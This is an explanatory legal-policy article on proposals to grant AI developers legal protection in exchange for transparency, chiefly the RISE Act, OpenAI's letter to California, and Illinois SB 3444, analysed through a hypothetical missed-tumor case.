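# Legal protection for AI developers in exchange for transparency: the RISE Act and OpenAI's letter to California

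## What legal protection are AI developers asking for, and what would they give in return?

The RISE Act and OpenAI's letter to Governor Gavin Newsom of California are two proposals from the summer of 2025 to give developers of artificial intelligence (AI) legal protection in return for certain commitments. The RISE Act, a bill in the United States Senate, would prevent injured people from bringing certain lawsuits against a developer that has published documents on how its AI product works. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked California to treat developers as complying with the state's AI rules once they have joined a European safety code or signed a safety agreement with a federal agency.

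The effect of either proposal depends on what the law provides now, which is easier to follow with a hypothetical case. A radiologist reads a patient's chest scan with the help of an AI product that marks suspicious areas. The product marks nothing, and the radiologist relies on that result and reports a clear scan. But the patient has a tumor, and by the time another doctor finds it, the cancer has spread.

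### Whom the patient can sue

The obvious defendant is the radiologist. Malpractice is a professional's failure to meet the profession's standard of care, which courts generally judge by what other specialists would have done, as Mello and Guha (2024) explain in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*. The patient must prove that the radiologist owed a duty of care, fell below the standard and thereby caused the injury. Radiologists are responsible for their readings whether or not they rely on AI, according to *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* (2025). But the patient must still show that trusting the AI product was unreasonable. That can be hard because AI models often work well for some groups of patients and badly for others, so the radiologist may have had no reason to doubt the output for that patient.

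AI also affects how jurors assign blame. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two invented cases, a missed brain bleed and a missed abnormality in the chest. Bernstein concluded that a radiologist who overlooks something the AI correctly found could fare worse than one who had no AI at all. In the tumor case, the AI gave the radiologist no such warning. AJMC (2026) reported that jurors were also less likely to side with the patient when they learned the AI's error rates. Error rates that a developer publishes may therefore help the doctor at trial.

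The patient might also sue the developer for negligence, which means harming someone by failing to take reasonable care. The patient would argue that the company tested its product poorly, or sold it for scans it could not read reliably. Courts have decided few such cases. A similar one, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), involved screening software that the court did not describe as AI. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to an Alabama clinic for heart tests in 2015 after his father died of a congenital heart defect. HeartWise, the developer, ran the clinic's measurements through its software and sent back a report that put his heart ultrasound in the "normal" range. Sampson died of a congenital heart condition about six weeks after the tests.

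His widow's negligence claim against HeartWise failed in the Alabama Supreme Court. The software license left final decisions about patients to the clinic, so the justices treated interpretation and diagnosis as the doctors' job. They sent the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors back to the lower court on procedural grounds, and they let a fraud claim over HeartWise's advertising go forward. The ruling is narrow, because the justices accepted that HeartWise was responsible for having accurate protocols in its software, and the widow had neither alleged nor offered evidence that the protocols were wrong. A patient who complained that an AI product overlooked a visible tumor would be making an argument close to the one she left out.

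As the importance of the license in that case shows, bargaining between hospitals and developers can affect how much compensation a patient gets and who pays it. Mello and Guha thought in 2024 that hospitals had more bargaining power and could make developers agree to pay for errors in a model's output. But Brian Sheppard, a Seton Hall law professor who studies malpractice litigation, told AJMC two years later that software companies would probably be better able to protect themselves.

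Product liability law gives the patient another way to sue the developer. Under strict product liability, the patient must prove that a defect in the product caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. The defect can be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. According to Lanphear (2026), a lawyer at a firm that defends companies in such suits, many courts call a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The patient could also argue that the developer should have warned radiologists about a kind of tumor its product tends to miss.

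But software may not be a "product" at all. Courts traditionally applied strict liability only to tangible things such as cars and drugs. They treated software as a service, for which the supplier is liable only if it was careless. That view is weakening. Lanphear finds that some courts compare individual features of an app with physical goods, while others ask whether the app as a whole resembles a mass-marketed product. Other courts separate the design of software from the content it delivers. *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a chatbot's conversations with a minor. A federal district court allowed claims about the chatbot's design, such as the lack of age checks, but dismissed claims about what it expressed. The tumor case could depend on whether a judge regards the unmarked scan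 as a malfunction or as advice.

Even a patient who clears that hurdle has to show what was wrong with the software. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions on physical injuries involving software, inside and outside health care. Plaintiffs struggled when they could show that the software had erred but not how or why. Few patients could explain why a model with millions of parameters missed a particular shadow. Ramakrishnan proposes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts borrow a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability for negligence cases, which would sometimes let a plaintiff rely on the failure itself as evidence of fault.

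The law on AI developers' liability is unsettled. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, found no clear framework for claims against them. In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that none of the lawsuits it had surveyed over health-related AI had produced findings on the merits. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law influence American courts, announced a project in 2024 that led to a draft of *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Its advisers were still due to discuss a draft in June 2026.

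### State law and preemption

The patient's claims against the radiologist and the developer rest mostly on state law, which judges have built up case by case and legislatures have amended. People disagree about how much the states differ. When Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act, her office complained in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) of a "patchwork" of liability standards. The law professor Gabriel Weil replied to similar complaints from another scholar in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), arguing that the basic elements of negligence are remarkably consistent from state to state.

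Congress can override, or "preempt", state law, and for medical devices this can block a patient's claim. Federal law forbids states to impose requirements on devices that differ from, or add to, those of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a case about a heart catheter that burst inside a patient, the Supreme Court applied that rule to lawsuits, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains. A manufacturer whose device has passed the FDA's full premarket approval is therefore largely protected from state injury claims. The Court had earlier refused the same protection for devices cleared through a lighter procedure, known as 510(k), because that procedure sets no requirements specific to the device. So whether the patient has a claim against the developer of the radiologist's software could depend on which procedure the software went through.

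Congress can also choose how much state law to displace. The Congressional Research Service notes that broad preemption is uncommon in health and consumer protection, which federal and state governments have both long regulated.

### Four kinds of protection

Lawmakers can protect a developer in several ways, which leave the injured person and the state with different options. Civil immunity limits the patient's options most. It means that a person cannot be held liable in a civil lawsuit for a given kind of harm, even if they were careless. If the developer had full immunity, the patient could recover damages only from the radiologist or the hospital, and would get nothing if neither had done anything wrong. The state could still regulate the developer.

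A cap on damages lets the patient sue but limits how much they can recover. The best-known American example is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for an accident to the maximum insurance available to it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that this arrangement gets money to victims quickly, but that capping liability does not reduce the harm.

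Under a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, a court assumes that the developer was careful unless the patient proves otherwise. This can add little protection, because a patient who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness, and the presumption makes that harder only if the statute requires unusually strong evidence to overcome it. The presumption should also make little difference to a strict liability claim, which does not depend on whether the developer was careful.

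Deemed compliance instead changes the relationship between a company and its regulator. The state treats the company as having met the state's rules because it has signed up to or met another set. The patient can still sue everyone involved, but the state gives up its own check on whether the company followed its rules.

Texas's 2025 AI act, which took effect in January 2026 as chapter 552 of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), includes versions of the last two devices. The act bans certain AI practices, including building systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. In enforcement cases, courts presume that a company used the reasonable care the act requires. A federally insured bank counts as complying with the discrimination ban if it obeys all federal and state banking laws.

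Texas also gives legal force to recognized AI standards. A company escapes liability if it both discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognized framework. That can be the generative AI profile of the risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, or another nationally or internationally recognized framework. Penalties for a violation that a company cannot cure range from $80,000 to $200,000.

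The Texas defenses would not help the developer against the patient. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, though state licensing agencies may add sanctions afterwards. The presumption and the NIST defense apply to the attorney general's suits, not to an injury claim. A separate provision does benefit the patient by requiring health care providers to disclose their use of AI by the day treatment begins, or as soon as possible in an emergency.

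In an ordinary negligence suit, following a standard helps a developer's defense but doesn't guarantee that it will win. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 ruling against the operators of a tugboat that sailed without a working radio receiver. This was common practice, but a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. Even if the developer in the tumor case showed that it had followed the NIST framework, a jury could decide that reasonable care required more.

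### The two proposals

Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, on June 12, 2025. It would give developers conditional immunity for errors their AI products make when a "learned professional" uses them to serve a client. The term covers licensed practitioners, such as physicians and lawyers, who owe clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgment. In return, the developer would have to publish and maintain a technical description of the product and the instructions that set its behavior, and tell professionals about its known limitations. In the tumor case, the patient would keep the malpractice claim against the radiologist but lose the negligence and product liability claims against a developer that had met the conditions, unless the developer had been reckless or worse. The immunity would not block a fraud claim like the one in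 *Sampson*. The American Institute of Physics, which tracks the bill, lists no cosponsors and no action after its introduction.

OpenAI made its request two months later in a letter from its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. Lehane asked California to treat some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, as "compliant with its state requirements". A developer would qualify by signing a parallel framework such as the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary code tied to the European Union's AI Act, or by entering a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models but does not regulate them. This would have required little new from OpenAI, which had already announced that it would sign the code and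 had committed to working with CAISI. The terms were also looser than those for Texas banks, which have to obey the other set of rules, not just sign up to them.

Unlike the RISE Act, Lehane's letter did not ask for immunity from suit, but the two proposals are easy to confuse, partly because both have been called safe harbors. The term fits both, since it covers any legal protection available only to those who meet stated conditions. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by a critic of the letter who writes as nomadsvagabonds, described OpenAI as seeking a "safe harbor" from California's regulations, and the RISE Act's immunity clause is headed "Safe Harbor Eligibility". The letter mentions liability only once, in a plea that California spare smaller developers "a liability regime that pushes them out". The word "requirements" can include the duties enforced in injury suits, as it does in medical device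 law, but Lehane was writing about regulation and safety testing, and OpenAI (2025) presented the letter the next day as a way to avoid duplicate rules. If Newsom had agreed, the patient with the missed tumor could still have sued the developer. The developer might have cited its compliant status as evidence of care, but no jury would have had to find that sufficient.

Supporters of trades like these argue that developers will invest more readily if they know their legal risks, and that offering protection gives them a reason to disclose or submit for testing what they might otherwise keep private. Critics worry that injured people will receive less compensation, or that states will lose their own check on developers, and that developers who face fewer consequences will do less to prevent harm.

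## What would the RISE Act protect, and on what conditions?

Senator Lummis's main argument for the RISE Act is that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their products responsibly, and that this risk holds back AI in medicine, law, engineering and finance. Her office called the bill the first targeted liability reform for "professional-grade AI" and said it would not create "blanket immunity", because developers would have to disclose their model specifications. In a post quoted by VentureBeat (2025), Lummis put more weight on openness, writing that "we can't let labs write the rules in the shadows". The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for the scenario *AI 2027*, advised her office on the draft.

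The bill, S. 2081, opens with findings that uncertainty about liability slows the adoption of useful technology, and that secrecy makes it hard for professionals to know when to use an AI product and for courts to assign responsibility when it fails. The findings also mention superintelligence and the future of human civilization, but the clauses that would have legal force are much narrower. No court has interpreted those clauses, so most of what follows is an interpretation of their wording.

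### Who could claim the immunity

The bill defines "developer" broadly to include any company that creates, trains or modifies an AI product, controls its design or intended uses, or sells it under its own brand. The developers in the tumor case could therefore include the laboratory that trained the underlying model, a medical software company that adapted it to chest scans, and a distributor that sold the product under its own brand. A hospital that retrained the product on its own patients' scans would probably count too.

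Each developer would have to qualify for the immunity separately, because the bill protects a developer only if that developer has published the required documents. This could be difficult for the software company, since the documents include guidance used in training, which the laboratory may never have shared. VentureBeat advised engineers to confirm that every upstream supplier had published its documents, because a missing document could expose the company that deployed the product to liability. The bill has no provision on whether a company may rely on a supplier's documents instead of its own.

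The hospital's liability is less clear. Lummis's office presented the bill as "clarifying" that professionals must still check an AI product's output, but the bill contains no such requirement. Malpractice claims survive only because the bill gives immunity to developers alone. A hospital that had modified the product might argue that it was also a developer and therefore immune for the product's errors. A court would probably still treat the radiologist's careless reading as a separate wrong, but a clause preserving malpractice claims would have removed the doubt.

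### What counts as an error

An "error" can be anything the product produces, does, recommends or leaves out that is untrue, invented, deceptive, misleading or incomplete in a way "that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". It can also be a failure to do something the product expressly or implicitly claims it can do. The unmarked scan seems to fit both descriptions.

Negligence also depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen, so the definition extends the immunity to ordinary carelessness. Suppose the developer never tested its product on scans from older machines, where a competent test would have shown that it misses tumors. A patient could normally claim negligence. Under the RISE Act the developer would be immune, provided that it had met the Act's documentation requirements and its conduct fell short of recklessness.

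The same wording may also deny immunity to developers that did nothing wrong. If no reasonable developer could have foreseen the harm, a false output is not an "error" of the kind that depends on foreseeability. This gap is probably small, because a negligence claim over unforeseeable harm would usually fail anyway, and a product's failure at its advertised task counts as an error whether or not anyone could have foreseen the result. The gap would matter most in a strict liability suit over a general-purpose model that did something nobody had advertised. The developer would then want to show that the harm was foreseeable, and the injured person would want to show that it was not. But the developer's evidence might also prove that it had known of the danger and ignored it, which could amount to recklessness.

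The grammar might help the developer, because a court could decide that the words about foreseeability apply only to "incomplete", the adjective next to them. Every false output would then be an error.

AI products can also cause harm without giving wrong answers. The Congressional Research Service found that most of the suits it surveyed over consumer health apps and similar products alleged violations of privacy law, such as sharing users' data with other companies. A developer that leaked the patient's scan would probably not be immune from liability for the leak, even if it had published everything the bill requires.

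### What a developer would have to publish

The developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and keep both up to date. The model card covers the product's training data sources, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards against errors. The developer must describe these "as rigorously as or more rigorously than industry peers". That standard seems to apply to the description and not to the testing, so a developer might meet it by thoroughly describing weak tests. The standard would also become stricter or looser as industry practice changed.

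The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior. It includes the system prompt, which is the standing text a model receives before a user's question, and anything else the model receives that the user cannot see. It also includes any "constitution", or guiding document, used in training, and the guidance given to people whose ratings help train the product. For the chest-scan product, the most useful part might be the guidance given to the radiologists who graded its early output. If they were told to penalize false alarms heavily, a doctor would have reason to be wary of a scan the product left unmarked.

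The developer must also give professionals "clear and conspicuous" documentation of the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the tasks it suits. This documentation need not be public. The arrangement resembles the learned intermediary doctrine in American drug law, under which a manufacturer must warn the prescribing physician rather than the patient. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, an article on AI misdiagnosis, argues that the doctrine fits generative AI poorly. The doctrine assumes that doctors can evaluate a product's risks, but a busy clinician may be less able than the developer to detect a fluent answer built on fabricated evidence. The RISE Act would also go further than the doctrine, which concerns warnings, because a developer that met the bill's conditions would also be immune from claims about the product's design.

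Developers could redact parts of the model specification, but not the model card. They could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to the product's safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. For example, a company could redact a formatting instruction that it considered commercially valuable, but not an instruction to leave low-confidence findings unmarked. Because the redaction rule is one of the conditions for immunity, a developer could lose its protection over a single improper redaction.

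The bill does not assign an agency to check whether developers meet the conditions. A developer would not register or seek approval, and a court would consider whether its documents were adequate only if an injured person sued and the developer claimed immunity. The bill also does not specify who would have to prove that the developer had met the conditions, though courts usually place that burden on a defendant who raises this kind of defense.

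### Four versions of the missed tumor

Suppose the developer met every condition, and its documentation warned that the product often overlooks tumors behind the heart, which is where the patient's tumor was. The patient could not sue the developer for negligence or for a defective product. The malpractice claim against the radiologist would be stronger than it is today, because the radiologist had ignored a published warning. The patient could probably also sue the hospital as the radiologist's employer. If the developer had not known about the weakness, it would still keep its immunity, because the documentation has to cover only "known" limitations. If the radiologist had then reasonably trusted the product, the patient might recover nothing from anyone.

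The timing matters more if the developer learns of the problem after release. Suppose it discovers on March 1 that the product misses tumors in patients with pacemakers, but doesn't publish an update until April 15. The bill allows 30 days, so the update was due by March 31. If a radiologist misread the scan of a patient with a pacemaker on April 8, the patient could sue the developer only by showing that the missing update caused the harm. The developer might answer that this radiologist never read its updates. A patient without a pacemaker could not use the lapse, because the warning would have made no difference to that scan. VentureBeat's summary that the "shield disappears" when a developer misses the deadline is therefore too broad. A patient who got past the immunity would still have to prove negligence or a defect under state law.

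A patient with a pacemaker whose scan was misread on March 20 would have a weaker case, because the deadline had not yet passed. The developer would ordinarily still be immune, even though it knew of the defect and the radiologist did not. The patient could argue that keeping quiet about a serious known danger was reckless, which would end the immunity regardless of the date. The patient could also argue that the developer had failed to maintain its documents "continuously", as the bill requires, although that word is hard to reconcile with a 30-day grace period. The patient could sue the radiologist for a misreading on either date, but a radiologist who had received no warning would have a good defense.

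The update rule has other weaknesses. The period for a new failure starts when the developer "discovers" it, not when a careful company would have, which favors developers that don't look hard for failures. A developer also has 30 days after deploying a new version to update its documents, so radiologists could spend a month using a product that its documents no longer describe. The rule also mistakenly refers to documentation described in subsection (a)(1), when the documentation for professionals is in (a)(2).

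A developer would lose its immunity for recklessness or willful misconduct, even if its paperwork was complete. If internal tests showed that the product missed four in ten early tumors, and managers released it anyway as a substitute for a second radiologist, the patient could sue the developer as well as the radiologist and the hospital. The bill does not define recklessness, which in American law generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. The patient would therefore need evidence of what the managers knew, most of which would be in the company's own files. A developer that had disclosed the four-in-ten figure on its model card might argue that it had left the decision to radiologists, but it is unclear whether that would be enough to keep its immunity. If the managers had instead advertised the product as reliable while knowing otherwise, the patient could also bring a fraud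 claim, which the bill leaves to state law.

A developer could be immune when a doctor uses its model but not when a patient uses the same model alone. The immunity would not apply, for example, if the patient had uploaded the scan to a chatbot at home, received a reassuring answer and put off seeing a doctor. A "learned professional" has to be a licensed individual, so a chatbot that behaves like a doctor does not count. The developer would be the obvious defendant, and perhaps the only one. But it is unsettled whether a chatbot's answer is a product, a question that arose in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The court in that case also allowed product liability claims against Google as the maker of a component, because its language model allegedly powered the chatbot. Character Technologies and Google would probably both be "developers" under the RISE Act, but neither could claim immunity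 for a minor's private conversations.

### Whose claims would disappear

The immunity depends on how someone used the product, regardless of who was hurt. Suppose a city hires an engineer to check the design of a footbridge, the engineer relies on an AI product, and the bridge collapses under a pedestrian. The client is the city, and the pedestrian had no say in choosing the engineer or the software. Yet the bill would displace "any claim arising under State law" against an immune developer for an error in professional use, with no exception for injured third parties. The pedestrian would probably lose the claim against the developer and have to rely on claims against the engineer or the city.

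The bill's definition of "client," however, may narrow the immunity. A client must engage a professional's services and rely on that professional's judgment. Radiology patients often never meet the radiologist, because another doctor orders the scan, and an unconscious patient in an emergency room cannot engage anyone. A patient's lawyer could argue that there was no client and therefore no immunity. A court might well answer that the referring doctor or the hospital had engaged the radiologist on the patient's behalf.

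Insurance disputes would be a better test of that argument. In one case described by the Congressional Research Service, members of a health plan allege that their insurer used an algorithm that let physicians deny batches of claims without meaningful review. The members had not hired the physicians who processed the insurer's claims, so the RISE Act would probably not protect the algorithm's developer against the members.

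The case also exposes a problem with the term "learned professional", which covers only someone who "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools". A doctor who approves whatever an algorithm produces is arguably not doing that, and the patient with the missed tumor could say the same of a radiologist who just accepted the unmarked scan. If a court agreed, the developer would lose its immunity because of someone else's carelessness, in the kind of case the bill is about. Judges might prefer to read the phrase as describing how the profession normally works.

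Some hospitals could also lose the ability to enforce contracts that require a developer to pay for its product's errors, since suits over such contracts normally arise under state law. The bill makes exceptions to immunity for claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation and conduct outside professional use, but it does not mention contracts. A court could treat the developer's promise as a waiver of its immunity, though the text gives little guidance. Claims under state consumer protection laws are also uncertain. Every state bans deceptive business practices, and many let consumers sue over them, but the exceptions would not cover a claim that a developer unknowingly misled people if the claim concerned an error in professional use.

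### What happened to the bill

The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Lummis introduced it, and it has gone no further. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as "Introduced" on August 3, 2026, with Lummis as the only named sponsor and no House companion. The tracker shows no later version, though it covers only selected bills.

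The bill sets an effective date of December 1, 2025, and would apply to conduct from that day on. If Congress passed it now without changing the date, it would cover past conduct and might extinguish claims that injured people already have.

There is little sign that another bill has absorbed the proposal. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a broad Senate proposal that includes an existing bill on digital replicas of people. But the broader proposal's general savings clause would preserve "generally applicable law", including common law, the source of most negligence claims. Other members of Congress want to expand developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue developers under a new federal claim, according to the law firm Steptoe. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill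 would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies while overriding state AI laws. A month later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

The RISE Act will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first. A member of the next Congress could introduce the same text, but it would get a new number and start again in committee. It would also need a new sponsor, because Lummis announced in December 2025 that she would not run again, according to AP's *US senator from Wyoming won't seek reelection in 2026 in Republican stronghold* (2025). Representative Harriet Hageman won Lummis's seat in November 2026, according to KSL's *Wyoming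 elects new U.S. senator, governor*. Hageman has sponsored a House bill on a different AI issue, which would let citizens sue when federal employees pressure AI companies to restrict what their models produce.

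## Is published documentation a fair price for immunity?

Even people who advised on the RISE Act doubted that it would make enough information public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027* and policy lead at the AI Futures Project, tentatively endorsed the bill in June 2025 because it would push developers toward transparency. According to VentureBeat, he worried that developers could opt out, disclose information too late, or redact too much.

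### Opting out

A developer that wants to keep its model specification secret can decline the immunity and risk being held liable in court. Its choice would depend on whether the lawsuits or the disclosure would harm it more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company selling the chest-scan product expects errors in professional use to cost it $3 million a year in damages, settlements and legal fees. Preparing the documents would cost $500,000 a year, and competitors who read them would take another $1 million of its profits. Publishing would leave the company $1.5 million a year better off. The laboratory that trained the underlying model also expects to lose $3 million a year to such lawsuits, but it believes that revealing its training constitution and its guidance to raters would cost it $20 million, so it would rather pay the $3 million. If the laboratory doesn't publish, the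 software company might lose its immunity too.

So the bill has the least influence on developers with the most valuable secrets, which supports Kokotajlo's worry that it would reveal little in the riskiest situations. It also has little influence when injured people rarely win. The plaintiffs in the cases Mello and Guha studied struggled to show how software had failed, and a developer that expects to defeat such claims has no reason to disclose much in exchange for immunity. If Congress made developers easier to sue, the same immunity would be worth more to them and more would publish.

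Supporters of the bill can answer that a developer that opts out is still liable, so the public gets either the documents or the ability to sue. That is a fair reply for injured patients, but a weaker one for people who want the documents because they worry about the most capable AI systems. A laboratory that uses such a system only internally has no professional customers, so it doesn't need the immunity and has no reason to publish in exchange for it.

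### Delay and redaction

Kokotajlo's second worry was that 30 days between a release and the required disclosure could be too long in a crisis. The 30 days would apply only to updates, because the documents for a new product would have to be public before its release. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) wrote that developers make small changes to their models almost weekly. At that pace, a product could be four versions ahead of its documents before the developer missed a deadline. A developer might also delay disclosure by a month by presenting a much more capable model as a "new version" of an old product, since the bill does not define the term.

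Kokotajlo suggested requiring companies to explain how each redaction serves the public interest, to prevent excessive redaction. The bill instead allows developers to withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety. That is stricter in one way, because a company could not hide a safety-related instruction even with a good public-interest argument. But the company would first decide what is related to safety, and readers could not check that decision without seeing the redacted text. The written justification might not help them either, because the bill does not specify who should receive it. A patient's lawyer could probably obtain the redacted text during a lawsuit, but only after the harm had happened.

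The rule could also force developers to publish too much. VentureBeat noted that system prompts and lists of known failures are useful to attackers. If a system prompt describes how a product detects attempts to manipulate it, the developer would lose immunity by redacting that description, because it is related to safety.

### Who carries the risk

Hamid Ekbia, a professor at Syracuse University, objected that the bill places the risk on the professionals who use AI. The lawyer Felix Shipkevich replied that developers cannot control every output of their products.

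Shipkevich's reply is more convincing against strict liability than against negligence, because a developer can take reasonable care without controlling every output. A bill based on his argument could have ended strict liability for developers and kept liability for negligence, but the RISE Act would end both when its conditions are met.

Ekbia's objection also needs some qualification, because radiologists are already responsible for their readings and the bill would not raise the standard of care. But the bill would probably make it harder for them to share the cost of a mistake with the developer. In many states, a defendant who pays an injured person can seek a contribution from others who helped cause the injury. The immunity would probably block a hospital's claim for contribution from the developer, because that claim would arise under state law.

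The immunity could also affect how many patients are harmed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer could prevent $5 million of expected harm to patients by spending $2 million on better testing and retraining, for a net gain to society of $3 million. Without immunity, the developer has a financial reason to spend the money if it expects lawsuits to make it pay for more than $2 million, or 40 percent, of the harm. If it expects most victims not to sue, or to lose, it might skip the precaution even under current law. With immunity, it would save nothing in damages by taking the precaution.

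Its customers might then pay for the precaution. Suppose 100 hospitals use the product and bear $3 million of the harm through malpractice claims, or $30,000 each. No hospital would spend $2 million to save $30,000, but each would gain if the developer made the product safer and raised its price by $20,000. This could happen only if the hospitals knew about the weakness. The best argument for the bill's trade is that hospitals would learn from a published warning what to demand, and it would be riskier for their radiologists to ignore the problem.

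The argument fails if nobody has found the weakness. Radiologists who reasonably trusted the product would then have a good defense, and malpractice claims might cost the hospitals only $1 million, or $10,000 each. The hospitals would have no financial reason to pay $20,000 more. Patients, who do not choose the software, would bear the other $4 million.

Gabriel Weil uses similar reasoning to argue for liability in general, in an essay published the day Lummis introduced the bill. The essay responds to a defense of a federal moratorium on state AI laws and does not address the RISE Act. Weil argues that users of a harmful product can switch to a competitor but third parties can't, so developers will spend too little on protecting third parties unless they have to pay for the harm. Liability also does not require regulators to agree in advance on how dangerous a product is. The developer in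 the example would have to estimate whether the precaution was worth $2 million, and it is likely to know more about that than a regulator.

Weil's argument is mostly for strict liability, though. He expects courts in negligence cases to ask whether a company followed well-established safety practices, not whether it should have built the system. If few developers used the $2 million precaution, a patient might lose a negligence case over its absence even without the RISE Act. The Act would then weaken deterrence less than the example suggests. Weil also responds to the claim that liability discourages innovation by arguing that companies will still have strong reasons to invest if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe.

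### Unaudited documents and a private alternative

Justin Bullock of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned that model cards could give a false sense of security if nobody audits them. The threat of a fraud claim would discourage developers from lying, but not from running weak tests and reporting the results accurately. If a developer reports in a model card that its product found 95 percent of tumors, a radiologist cannot easily tell whether the developer chose easy scans.

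Under Ball's 2025 proposal, developers would get legal protection only if they opted in to oversight by a private body, which would certify that they met a heightened standard of care. The government would authorize and supervise several competing bodies. These bodies might compete by lowering their standards, so the proposal includes safeguards against that.

The protection would also cover different harms. Certification would shield a developer from injury claims over customers' misuse of its models, such as when a criminal uses a chatbot to defraud people. The radiologist in the tumor case did not misuse the product, so the patient could still sue a certified developer. Ball also considers weaker forms of protection, such as a cap on damages or a presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care. Either would leave an injured person with a possible claim.

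Ball compares AI with telephone and electricity networks, whose operators are generally not liable for what customers do with them. The comparison does not support the RISE Act, which covers the product's own errors. An AI that misses a tumor is more like a badly maintained power line that causes a fire, and Ball acknowledges that the electricity company can be liable for such a fire. He also notes that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country, but the RISE Act would not put any regulator in charge of developers.

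His criticism of injury lawsuits applies more widely. Few cases reach trial, juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and only about half of the money paid in compensation goes to victims. In the federal program for vaccine injuries, which compensates people without an ordinary lawsuit, victims get an estimated 85 percent. But the RISE Act would not create a compensation program, so a patient who could no longer sue the developer would get no money from the developer.

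### State power

In *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills*, the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry, urges lawmakers to reject the RISE Act. It argues that such bills work like a moratorium because they block states from passing and enforcing their own laws on how people use AI. In 2025 the House included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in its budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Proskauer, 2026).

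The RISE Act is much narrower than that moratorium. PYMNTS, a business news site, pointed out that Lummis's bill would limit state law on liability but not on the design of AI systems, and only when professionals use products from developers that met its conditions. Texas could still make hospitals disclose their use of AI, for example. But a state could not create a new right to sue an immune developer over errors in professional use. It is less certain whether a state attorney general could seek penalties for those errors. The bill refers to "civil liability" and "any claim arising under State law", and a developer could argue that these terms include civil penalties. If courts agreed, the AI Now Institute's objection would be stronger.

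### The same trade for catastrophes

In February 2026, Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which would give developers immunity for much larger harms. The bill defines "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

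SB 3444 would give a developer immunity if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. The protocol sets out how the company tests for critical harms and tries to prevent them, and the report summarizes the test results when the model comes out. Unlike the RISE Act, the bill would require a developer to follow its published protocol, but only "prior to the release" of the model. A company that promised to monitor its model for misuse but stopped a month after release might therefore keep its immunity, unless stopping was reckless. A developer could also skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks from one it had already evaluated.

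The thresholds would have the odd effect of protecting developers from lawsuits over larger disasters but not smaller ones. If a model helped someone make a nerve agent that killed or seriously injured 99 people, the victims and their families could sue the developer for negligence. If the number were 100, none of them could sue a developer that met the conditions.

SB 3444 also accepts European and federal frameworks. A developer with a substantially similar safety protocol would count as meeting the conditions if it agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the legal basis for the EU Code of Practice. It could instead sign an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for testing and letting the government release information about evaluations of public models. The two routes resemble those in OpenAI's letter to Newsom, but they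 would lead to immunity from lawsuits, which the letter did not request.

OpenAI supported SB 3444. Caitlin Niedermeyer, from its global affairs team, testified for the bill and warned against a "patchwork" of inconsistent state requirements (PPC Land, 2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would make developers liable for certain harms to children.

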